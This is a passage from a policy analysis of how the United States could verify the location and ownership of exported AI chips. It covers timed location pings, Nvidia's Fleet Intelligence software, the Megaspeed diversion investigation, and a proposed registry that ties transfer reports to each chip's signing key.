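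| GPS | A receiver works out its position from satellite signals | About 3 to 100 m | Easy to fake, and reception is poor indoors | No |
| Network-based estimate | Software infers position from nearby networks, phone masts or wifi routers | About 50 to 500 m in most cities | Relies on insecure public systems | No |
| Video check | Staff film the racks for an auditor | The rack on screen | Staff can stage the scene or fake the video | No |
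| Mail-in check | The owner posts chips to an inspector | At most, where the parcel came from | The owner can bring the chips back before posting them | No |

The four methods that failed all did so on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. IAPS found that equipment costing as little as $200 can imitate GPS satellite signals, so a chip in Shenzhen could report a position in Singapore, precise to a few metres. GPS works well for phones because most users have no reason to fake their own location, but a smuggler does. A rough measurement is therefore more useful than GPS for this purpose if it is harder to fake.

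Video has become less trustworthy as AI has improved. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warns that an owner could use AI to fake a video feed of racks that aren't there. An auditor can make this harder by directing the camera live and asking staff to open a particular cabinet or read out a serial number, but still has less control than an inspector in the room.

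Only two methods passed, so CSET compared their costs. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the expected number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

This one-sided result comes from 10 million modeled scenarios, not from observed smuggling. Running so many shows that the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of assumptions, but it wouldn't reveal a mistaken assumption that all the scenarios share, such as how often smugglers manage to defeat pings. The result is still easy to believe, because the costs of pings and inspections grow so differently. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is less than $10 a chip, and checking them every day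 costs little more than checking them once a month. An inspector has to travel to each site for every visit, so the cost of inspections rises with the number of sites and visits.

Cost matters to BIS, which would have to enforce any location rule. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar thinks even that would not fully close the agency's resource gap.

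CSET does not recommend relying on pings alone. Feldgoise says they have "serious limitations", and the researchers would keep physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. Voltgrid News reports that CSET found pings can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres or show who is using a chip. It also relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Avellar adds that timing checks reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. The checks work only once the chips are plugged in, so a reseller could divert a sealed crate before any check had been run.

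Avellar suggests using pings as the first check and sending an auditor or inspector when something looks wrong. CSET would initially let companies choose any method that meets its four criteria. That flexibility is useful for data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security reasons, since their chips can't answer a landmark's pings and would need visits instead.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

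Nvidia already offers software that reports on its customers' chips, but it built the software for purposes other than checking location. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional tool to help data-centre operators save power, spot overheating and find failing parts. It also said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The company released the finished service, Fleet Intelligence, for free in 2026.

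The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent collects data on power use, temperature, workload, memory, network links and errors, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Customers see their own chips on a dashboard, where they can group machines by physical site or cloud location. The agent can read this data but can't change the server's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it sends. The company says it will gather anonymous information about faults across all users to help predict failures.

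The service can also check a chip's identity and firmware. The chip signs measurements of its own configuration, and another Nvidia service compares them with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or at the customer's request, and they work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but can't run these checks on it. The Japanese company with 1,000 H100s in Osaka could therefore use the dashboard, but not to prove which chips it had.

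On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It said the software let customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits" and covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That number is less than a quarter of the estimated number of advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

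Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, a status Megaspeed once held. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. He was less happy about the wider rules, which he said added another layer of compliance for honest buyers who had already passed screening.

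Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say which chip generations the requirement covers, what happens to operators who refuse, or whether BIS will see any data outside an audit. The requirement does not cover buyers that aren't neoclouds, such as the Nagoya studio.

The most important open question is how the software determines location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses communication delays as well as data from the servers. Nvidia's own descriptions of the tool don't mention timing or landmark servers. If the location is simply the site under which the customer enrolled the machine, the tool only displays what the customer declared. An attestation proves that a genuine chip signed a message, but not where the chip was at the time. Because the agent runs on the customer's own server,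 a dishonest customer could alter any information that the chip hasn't signed. CSET rejected inventory-management software on security grounds, and Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia has described it, looks closer to that category than to a ping-based check. Adding timed challenges from servers outside the customer's control would fix much of this, at least for the chips that can attest.

### Whether the technology is ready

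The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia told him something different in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing.

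Foster wants the bill to pass, and his account is one side's memory of a conversation. But Nvidia had a chance to dispute it and did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The association also has an interest, since its members would have to build the mechanisms and explain them to foreign customers.

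The two statements may also be about different things. Nvidia's engineers could be confident that they can make a chip sign a timed challenge, while the association doubts that anyone can run the whole system across dozens of countries with owners who are trying to cheat. Foster's account is plausible for the chip itself, because Blackwell chips already sign messages and timing a reply relies on known physics. "Untested" is a fairer objection to the whole system, because the experiments in Europe and the United States measured how well timing locates computers on those networks, which is very different from policing hundreds of thousands of AI chips in Southeast Asia.

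Campaigners on both sides claim more than this evidence supports. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, calls location verification "proven technology" and says it can work at scale. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. It also argues that a chip's location doesn't reveal whom the chip serves, which is also true of the data centre in Osaka. Landmarks could still detect a chip that had left its permitted country.

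Nvidia could settle much of the argument with a pilot. It could run timed checks on a few thousand chips at sites that inspectors had already visited, publish how often the checks wrongly failed a chip, and then pay a team to try to fake a location. The results would matter even more under the law that Foster plans to propose next year, which would require advanced GPUs to have an operating licence, verified before they could connect. If that licence check relied on location, a change to an internet provider's routing could stop a legal data centre from running, whereas a false alarm under the current bill might lead to a notice to BIS and an inspection.

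## Which questions each record can answer, and whether reports become redundant

A failed location check identifies a chip for BIS to investigate, but not whom to question about it. Before it can bring a case, the agency has to find out who owned the chip, who was using it and whether a licence covered the move.

The table compares the two records at their best, assuming that buyer and seller both confirm a transfer report that lists serial numbers, and that the chip answers timed challenges every day.

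| What BIS needs to know | Transfer report | Signed and timed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Which chip is it? | Moderate: a serial number, if nobody mistyped or invented it | Strong: a signature that only that chip's key can produce |
| Where is it? | Weak: the address the owner gave | Strong for ruling out a distant country, weak for finding the building |
| Since when? | Moderate: the dates of sale and delivery | Strong while the checks continue, nothing before the first one |
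| Who owns it? | Moderate: a named buyer who has confirmed the sale | Nothing |
| Who controls the owner? | Weak, unless the form asks for the ultimate parent and somebody checks | Nothing |
| Who uses it? | Weak: the purpose the buyer gave at the time | Nothing |
| Why did it move? | Moderate: a sale, loan or repair, with invoices to compare | Nothing |
| Did a licence or exemption cover the move? | Moderate: a licence number that BIS can look up | Weak: at most, whether the chip is still in the approved area |

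Location checks are better than ownership-transfer reports at identifying a chip and showing where it has been. They reveal nothing about who owns the chip, because the secret key is tied to the hardware and stays the same when the owner changes.

BIS may need both records even when each gives a date. Daily checks could show that a chip left Johor between 9 and 10 March, which is more precise than any report. But if the owner had sold the chip on 3 March, BIS would need the transfer report to know to question the buyer first.

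Neither record helps much to identify who uses a chip. A cloud company can take on a new customer a week after filing an honest report. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software measures how busy a chip is, but a chip can be just as busy for a Thai bank as for a Chinese AI developer. An investigator would need the cloud company's rental contracts and login records to tell the two customers apart.

### The case for relying on location

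The argument for dropping the reports is based on the purpose of the controls. The United States wants to keep China from getting large amounts of computing power, and a chip in a Shanghai data centre adds to China's computing power regardless of its paperwork. Daily timing checks test directly whether a chip is in China, while a report describes a single moment and may be out of date a week later.

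The checks are also cheap compared with the chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is about the price of 280 top Nvidia chips at $45,000 each.

Transfer reports are least reliable when they come from the people BIS most wants to catch. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually goes through a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia, which imports the chips legally. The smugglers then relabel the chips and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears, so a transfer report would give BIS the name of a company that no longer exists.

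Written promises have failed in at least one recent case. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds Nvidia chips into servers, requires its customers to give written assurances against diversion. In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data centre had a Gigabyte system containing 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. Regular timing checks would at least have shown that the chips had stopped responding from where they were supposed to be.

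### The case for keeping the reports

Paper records connected the Shanghai system to a buyer. Bloomberg had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days after Bloomberg's report, Gigabyte said it had traced them to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte did not name the customer or know how the servers had reached Shanghai, and it said that neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it. If the law had required a transfer report, a government agency could have had the customer's name since 2025.

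Gigabyte's record of who bought the servers was useful, although the customer may have lied about its plans. Smugglers often have to buy from an honest company at some point, and that company's report can be accurate even if every later one is false. This is probably the best answer to the objection that liars will file false reports.

A more basic problem with relying on location is that whether a chip is legal often depends on who has it. Suppose two neighbouring data centres in Johor, one owned by an American cloud company and the other by a Malaysian company, each receive eight new servers in December 2026. Under the November rule, the American company can receive its servers without a licence if the seller files the required report, but the Malaysian company's supplier needs a licence. Landmark servers in Singapore would get much the same replies from both buildings.

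Chips can also change hands without moving. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that thousands of Nvidia B300 chips bought for data centres that rent to Chinese companies have come up for resale since BIS announced the rule. Some buyers may take over the racks where they stand, in which case the pings would look the same before and after the sale, even if the new owner's parent company was in Beijing.

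### How the answer depends on the law

Much of the argument for relying on location is sound, but its weak point under today's rules is the claim that location is the most important fact. A timed reply is much harder to fake than a form, and repeating the check costs little. Transformer describes a successful demonstration on H100s that used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, so the method doesn't need the newest chips.

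Finding an unlicensed chip in Shanghai is strong evidence of a violation, but finding one in Osaka proves little until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knows who owns it and who rents it. Location checks also can't show whether data centres and chip exporters have investigated their customers as BIS requires, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China and the other restricted countries.

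Reports on sales inside Japan would be of little use to BIS if only the destination country mattered. Suppose Congress replaced the current tests with a single rule that no advanced AI chip may enter China. The company in Osaka could then legally rent its chips to a Chinese developer or sell them to a Chinese firm's Japanese subsidiary, and BIS would no longer need to know the buyer's parent company or purpose.

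Even then, BIS would want to know who held each chip so that it could question someone if the chip disappeared. It would also need some record of chips that couldn't respond to a location check because they were in storage or offline. A list of current holders, updated perhaps once a year, might be enough. Reports of every sale would therefore be nearly redundant under this simpler law, but American policy has been moving away from it since BIS introduced the headquarters test in late 2023.

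### What investigators know about Megaspeed's chips

The Megaspeed investigation shows how hard these questions are to answer without a chip registry or routine location checks. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement does not include a chip count or any findings from the inspection.

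Nvidia's account has been less clear. In mid-November 2025 it said its inventory checks had found everything where it should be, according to Bloomberg reporting recounted in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). In December it said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it had found there. Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy.

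The number of chips is also in dispute. Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. Trade data from Malaysia list roughly $787 million worth of Nvidia GB300s, at least 17,544 chips in all, arriving for Megaspeed in November 2025. That was five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to the company. Both could be true if the chips came from other Nvidia customers. If the law had required every seller to report its sales to Megaspeed, BIS could have added up the total itself.

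Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request. They found server racks that appeared never to have been unpacked, but no GPUs (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). The article's source, a senior Indonesian official who was not authorised to speak to the press, alleged that most of the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed bought had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had then travelled to China, possibly by private jet.

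The search is fairly good evidence that nobody had installed the chips at that site, but much weaker evidence of where they went. Megaspeed also rents space in an industrial estate east of Jakarta, and a company can have a good reason to leave racks empty, such as a construction delay. If the chips had already been running somewhere, daily location checks would have helped distinguish a delay from diversion.

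The Gigabyte servers are stronger evidence that restricted chips reached China, but they don't prove that Megaspeed sent them. Bloomberg linked the Shanghai data centre to Alice Huang. Reuters separately found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to her had used up to $270 million of AI equipment to raise financing, and much of that equipment was listed at the same site. Shipping records show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware from suppliers that included a Gigabyte unit. But the customer Gigabyte identified was Malaysian, and The Jerusalem Post reports that Gigabyte would not say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

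### Who controlled Megaspeed and who used its chips

Accounts of Alice Huang's role differ. Reuters describes Megaspeed as a company she formerly controlled, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. According to a person familiar with the call, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official in the summer of 2026 that she was "not as important" there as she claimed. US authorities accuse her of ties to Beijing. The headquarters test depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so such ties don't settle it, though they could matter a great deal to a criminal investigation. To apply the test, BIS needs records of who owned Megaspeed on the date of each purchase.

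The dispute over use centres on Alibaba, the Chinese technology company whose commitment helped Megaspeed raise money. In November, BIS blacklisted both Megaspeed and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Reuters identified as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would take legal action to protect its reputation.

Whether this part of the case was legal depends heavily on where the chips were. If Megaspeed's chips stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba used them over the internet, the arrangement may well have been legal before the November rule. If they were in Shanghai without a licence, somebody had broken the export rules. Regular pings could have done much to show which of these happened, so the case partly supports relying on location checks. But pings could not have shown who was behind the company, or how many chips it had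 bought and never switched on.

BIS has acted without publicly settling any of this. On 23 November it filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export regulations, and BIS will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not find that any took place. The outlet had found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed by 24 November.

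On the same day, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was still investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Singapore had earlier investigated Alice Huang and released her because it had no basis for further prosecution. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

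Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). So the company is still counting its chips about two years after Commerce began investigating. Because its own lawyers are running the count, outsiders will have more reason to believe the result if it includes serial numbers they can compare with the suppliers' records.

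### Doubts about both records

Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, called chip tracking a mirage in a Tech Policy Press essay. His objections go beyond the difficulty of knowing whom a chip serves. He argues that tracking features would give hackers a new target and that owners could hide a chip's location by sending pings through other computers. He also expects law-abiding American companies to bear most of the cost while sophisticated smugglers find ways around the system.

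Rerouting doesn't defeat timed checks, because a detour only adds delay. The security concern is more serious. Signing a random number doesn't require a GPS receiver or a radio beacon, but a database of where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to thieves and hostile governments. The concern is greater for a chip registry, because it would contain street addresses, while a ping can locate a chip to within about 32 km at best.

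Hoefer prefers better customer vetting, closer oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud companies. All three depend on knowing who holds the chips and who uses them, so his argument against location tracking also supports better ownership records.

The main objection to ownership records is that BIS may not have the staff to read them. Transformer described the agency's resources in 2025 as "extremely constrained", and a form that nobody reads won't catch anyone. Some invented but plausible numbers show where the work would fall. Suppose owners resell 500,000 chips a year in lots of 50, an officer needs half an hour to read each report, and one report in twenty leads to a 40-hour inquiry:

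500,000 ÷ 50 = 10,000 reports

10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000 hours of reading

10,000 ÷ 20 × 40 = 20,000 hours of inquiries

If an officer works 1,800 hours a year, reading the reports would take about three officers and following them up would take eleven. Software could do most of the reading if BIS collected the reports in a standard format. Inquiries are harder to automate, but limiting them to one report in a hundred would reduce the number of officers needed by about nine. Location checks could help BIS choose which reports to investigate. New filings would achieve little without new investigators, as sceptics argue, but the work comes mostly from suspicious cases, which BIS would have to investigate however it learned of them.

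### Nvidia's private customer lists

Nvidia may now be collecting some of this information itself. Faisal, citing a report in The Information, writes that neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers and the capacity each one needs before it will allocate them any chips. Nvidia can also take back chips if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. The company declined to comment and has not published the requirements.

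The lists name the buyer and the companies that will use the chips, whereas transfer reports usually leave out the users. Nvidia gets the names before it ships anything. It also has strong leverage over neoclouds, because demand for its chips exceeds supply and it could move a neocloud that refuses to cooperate to the back of the queue. BIS would need a new rule, and probably years of diplomacy, to get the same information from foreign companies.

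But the lists have serious weaknesses as a substitute for public reports. As far as anyone outside Nvidia knows, BIS has no automatic access to them. They describe the customers a neocloud expects to have, and those can change once the chips are running. Nvidia also has mixed motives. It wants to avoid another Megaspeed, but the investment bank Jefferies estimates that the November rule could cost it $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue next year. Its undercount of Megaspeed's chips also suggests its knowledge of sales through partners is incomplete.

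Nvidia's standards differ from the government's too. Before the November rule, it said it would not sell to companies that rented more than 50% of their GPU capacity to Chinese firms. Take a neocloud with 10,000 H100s that rents 4,000 of them to a Chinese developer. At 40%, it is within Nvidia's limit, but it is supplying more than five times the computing power that the new rule allows without a licence:

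4,000 × 15,800 ≈ 63,000,000 TPP

A neocloud with only 500 H100s could rent them all to the same developer and stay below the government's threshold while breaking Nvidia's limit. Some distributors are stricter than both the government and Nvidia, and have told neoclouds they won't supply Nvidia chips if any capacity goes to Chinese companies. BIS can't assume that a company that passes one of these private checks also complies with the law.

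The lists also cover only neoclouds that ask Nvidia for chips. If one of them sells its B300s to another company, Nvidia may never learn who the new owner's customers are unless that company also asks Nvidia for chips.

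## Tying a transfer report to one identifiable chip

A transfer report usually identifies hardware by the serial number on a label, but a location check identifies a chip by its signature. Suppose a neocloud reports selling 64 chips, and landmark servers later get replies from 64 chips near the buyer's data centre. Those replies could be coming from chips the buyer already owned, while the chips in the report are in Shenzhen. BIS can compare the two records only if the report identifies each chip in a way that can be matched to its signature.

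### The numbers on a server and its chips

An eight-chip server has a serial number on its maker's label. The chips inside usually sit on small boards, called modules, that plug into a larger baseboard, and these parts have their own serial numbers. Nvidia (2023) says in a customer guide that each of its GPUs has a sticker with a serial number and a bar code. The guide's sample records for a baseboard and a GPU module show the same serial number, probably because they are only illustrations, but a report form should still have a field for which part each number belongs to.

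Technicians can also read some of these numbers through software. Nvidia explains in the manual for nvidia-smi, its GPU monitoring program, that the serial number the program displays matches the one printed on the board, but that several GPUs on one board may share it. Each GPU also has its own UUID (universally unique identifier), which does not appear on any label, so a clerk inspecting a sealed crate can read the server's number but not the UUIDs of the chips inside.

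| Identifier | Can a filing clerk see it? | Can someone copy or move it? |
|---|---|---|
| Server's serial number | Yes, on the label | Yes, by moving the label or printing another |
| Board's serial number | Only with the server open, unless the maker puts it on the packing list | Yes, in the same way |
| Serial number or UUID read by software | No, a technician has to run a program | The number stays in the hardware, but anyone can edit a printout |
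| Device identity key | No, but a file can list the public key that goes with it | Anyone can copy the public key, but only the chip should be able to sign |

American prosecutors allege that smugglers have already exploited how easily labels can be moved. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the defendants put non-working replicas of servers in warehouses in Southeast Asia after sending the real ones to China. Before a Commerce Department check in December 2025, one of them and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and reattach serial-number stickers. Fortune (2026) reports that the scheme allegedly involved thousands of replicas. An inspector who only compared the stickers with the export paperwork could have found that they matched.

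Asking for serial numbers read by software would have exposed the replicas, because a machine that doesn't work can't run the program. But an owner who still has some working servers could edit the output to show the serial numbers of missing chips.

### What the device identity key adds

The secret device identity key has a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures but not to produce them. A seller can therefore list public keys in a report without letting anyone impersonate the chips.

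Nvidia fuses the secret into the chip during manufacturing and issues a certificate, a signed statement of which public key belongs to the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's GPUs, describes a chain of five certificates. The first four are Nvidia's root certificate, one for the chip model, one for the authority that certifies finished chips, and one for the individual chip. The chip itself signs the fifth, which covers a separate attestation key that the chip uses to sign its messages. Someone checking a message verifies each certificate in the chain and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them.

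The chip derives its attestation key from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so a firmware update probably changes that key. The device identity key pair does not change, so a registry should record its public key and use the certificates to connect each signed message to that key.

Other chipmakers use factory keys to prove where a chip came from. Erik Wood of the German chipmaker Infineon described his company's system in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Infineon considered doing the final programming in isolated secure rooms, but this would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. Instead, it put a key in each chip, so a customer can confirm that the chip is genuine without seeing its paper trail. The customer then gets a token online to take over the chip's security settings.

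A registry of AI chips also needs transfer reports, because a chip gives the same proof of origin after five sales as after one. Only a report that lists the chip's key can connect that proof to an owner.

### A procedure for binding the two records

No government runs the following procedure yet, but Nvidia's recent chips can already do the signing.

1. At the factory, the maker sends the registry each chip's public key and certificate, along with its model and board serial number.
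2. When the owner sells some chips, it files a report listing their public keys. The registry checks that the seller is the registered owner of every chip on the list, and gives the report a number.
3. The buyer installs the chips. The registry sends each one a challenge containing the report's number and a new random number, and the chip signs both.
4. The buyer confirms that it has received the chips and declares the site.
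5. The registry creates a new entry for each chip, links it to the previous entry and stores the signature with it.

The maker could add the first step to work it already does. According to Nvidia's documentation for some of its network switches, certificate authorities for each manufacturing facility issue the devices' identity certificates. If GPU production works similarly, the system that issues the certificates could also copy each new public key to the registry.

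The random number stops the buyer from reusing an old signature. The report's number ties the signature to one sale, so an auditor could check years later which transfer the chip had signed for, without trusting the registry's logs. The buyer still has to confirm, because a chip will sign for anyone running it, including a thief or a repair shop.

A signature alone doesn't show where the chip is, so the registry could send the challenge through a landmark server and time the reply. The same signed reply would then be part of both the transfer record and the location record. The signature would identify the chip named in the report, and the reply time would put an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server on the day the buyer confirmed the sale.

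Distributors and resellers are harder to include because they often sell crates without opening them. The maker could supply a file of public keys with each crate, and the reseller could pass it on with the report. The registry would mark the transfer as unsigned until somebody installed the chips. If a crate stayed unsigned for six months, BIS could ask to see it. A smuggler could still move the crate during those months, but the registry would have the name of the last company that accepted it.

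### One server and a replacement board

The animation studio in Nagoya bought eight servers from the American cloud company in September 2028. One of them, labeled JH-07, has eight chips with public keys K1 to K8. The cloud company files report 3107, which lists all eight chips. After the studio installs the server, the registry sends each chip a challenge containing "3107" and a different random number.

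Seven chips sign correctly, but K5 has a loose connection and doesn't respond. The registry can move seven entries to the studio and leave K5 under the cloud company's name until it signs. A technician reseats the module, K5 signs the next day, and the registry completes the transfer. Existing attestation services can also report on chips individually. Intel's, for example, can check up to eight Nvidia GPUs in one request and return a result for each.

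In February 2029 the baseboard develops a fault, and the server maker replaces it under warranty together with all eight modules. The server keeps its label but now contains K9 to K16.

| Date | Server label | Chips inside | Change in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | JH-07 | K1 to K8 | Server maker to cloud company |
| September 2028 | JH-07 | K1 to K8 | Cloud company to studio |
| February 2029 | JH-07 | K9 to K16 | K1 to K8 from studio to repair centre, K9 to K16 from repair centre to studio |

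If the registry had recorded only the label, its entry would not change, and eight chips worth about $320,000, at $40,000 each, could be sent anywhere from the repair centre. This would also put the studio in an awkward position, because the new chips would respond to location checks from Nagoya with keys that nobody had linked to the studio, and the old chips would have stopped responding.

To prevent this, the repair centre and the studio file two reports with the same repair order number. Technicians already need numbers for individual chips to make repairs. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page explains how to find a failed GPU by its serial number or UUID. A repair order could also include the public key.

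A chip that has burned out can't sign, so the procedure needs an exception for it. If K3 were dead, the repair centre could report the chip's board serial number with a photograph and keep the module for possible inspection, and the registry would mark K3 as dead. If K3 signed a message again, BIS would know that the repair centre had been wrong or had lied. Without a check like this, someone could easily explain missing chips by claiming they had failed under warranty.

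### Choices for the registry's designers

Listing only whole servers would cut the number of entries by seven-eighths, but the registry would lose track of chips replaced in ordinary repairs or swapped deliberately. Having fewer entries also helps little if software collects the keys. A good compromise is one entry per server that lists its eight chips, so that people file by server while the registry tracks each chip. In larger systems, nvidia-smi can also report the serial number of a GPU's chassis and the GPU's position inside it. These details help a technician find the right chip, but the registry must still identify it by its key.

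The designers also have to decide who holds the list of keys. Nvidia is the obvious first holder because it creates the certificates and already publishes the ones it uses for attestation through a public web service. It also runs the services that verify a GPU's evidence, supply the expected firmware measurements and report revoked certificates. Even Intel's service sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia for verification.

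Relying on Nvidia alone would mean trusting a company with billions of dollars of sales at stake. Because public keys aren't secret, BIS or an independent registry could hold a complete copy of the list and check the signatures itself. It would still need Nvidia to supply new keys and report revocations. To detect missing keys, BIS could compare the number of keys with the quarterly counts that foundries file, after allowing for chips that fail testing and sales that foundries don't have to report. A chip that answered with a valid Nvidia certificate but wasn't on the list would be direct evidence of an omission.

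Chips already in use could join the registry if their owners ran a program that sent in the certificates and signed a challenge. Owners would attach an invoice, since running a chip doesn't prove they bought it. Smugglers wouldn't volunteer, but BIS could follow up on the gaps. If Nvidia's records showed 10,000 chips going to one distributor's customers and owners enrolled 9,200, BIS could ask the distributor about the other 800, though some would be in storage or scrapped. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement for neoclouds could quickly bring in many of the newer chips.

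Fleet Intelligence doesn't attest Hopper chips such as the H100, but this seems to be a limit of the service, not the hardware. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes using a key fused onto the GPU to verify its identity in both generations. A registry could therefore enrol H100s with other software. The A100, released in 2020, does not support this kind of attestation. For A100s, the registry could record the board serial number and UUID, ask for photographs, and label the entry as unsigned so nobody gives it too much weight. A government might reasonably accept weaker evidence for an A100 because it has less than a third of an H100's total processing performance.

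Owners have good reasons to worry about confidentiality because a full register would attract thieves and show rivals how much computing power each company had. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists privacy for chip owners among the problems researchers still have to solve.

The registry could keep the names of owners, the key list and the location measurements in separate databases, and log every search that combined them. A buyer checking a second-hand chip could submit its key and the seller's name and receive only "yes" or "no". This would expose the broker who bought the Nagoya servers without showing the buyer what else the studio owned. Because the keys never change, a customer who rented many machines from a cloud company could collect their keys over several months and estimate the size of the company's fleet.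 The registry can't prevent this, but a cloud company could limit which customers can request attestations.

### Fingerprinting a chip without its key

If someone with physical access to a chip extracted its secret key, another machine could produce that chip's signatures. Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks among the threats that Nvidia's protection does not cover. The risk continues after a chip leaves service. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that secrets from retired hardware could in theory give a GPU an entirely different identity. A registry should close the entries of scrapped chips and treat any later signature from them as suspicious.

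Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny differences that arise in manufacturing. Their program makes the processing units inside a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies slightly from chip to chip, and the program records it as a fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which parts of the chip take part in the race and how long each one waits, so a different seed produces a different fingerprint.

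Before selling the chip, the maker would run the program with many seeds and store the resulting fingerprints. Later, a trusted server would send the chip one of those seeds, kept secret until then, and compare the new fingerprint with the stored one. Each seed can be used only once, like the random number in a challenge.

Tee and Happel tested the method on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs that they rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the stored record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip from a single run 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they took the better match from two runs, accuracy rose to 100% (98.5% to 100%). In another test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly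 different fingerprints.

Earlier work had found that supposedly identical GPUs can be told apart. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) did this through a web browser, using small differences in speed between the units inside each GPU. Tee and Happel add the seeds and apply the idea to location checks on data-centre chips.

Their result is encouraging, but 24 chips is a very small sample for a registry that might hold hundreds of thousands. The more chips there are, the more likely it is that two will have similar fingerprints. Even if accuracy didn't fall at all, the bottom of the interval for paired runs would allow 1,500 errors in 100,000 checks:

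100,000 × (1 − 0.985) = 1,500

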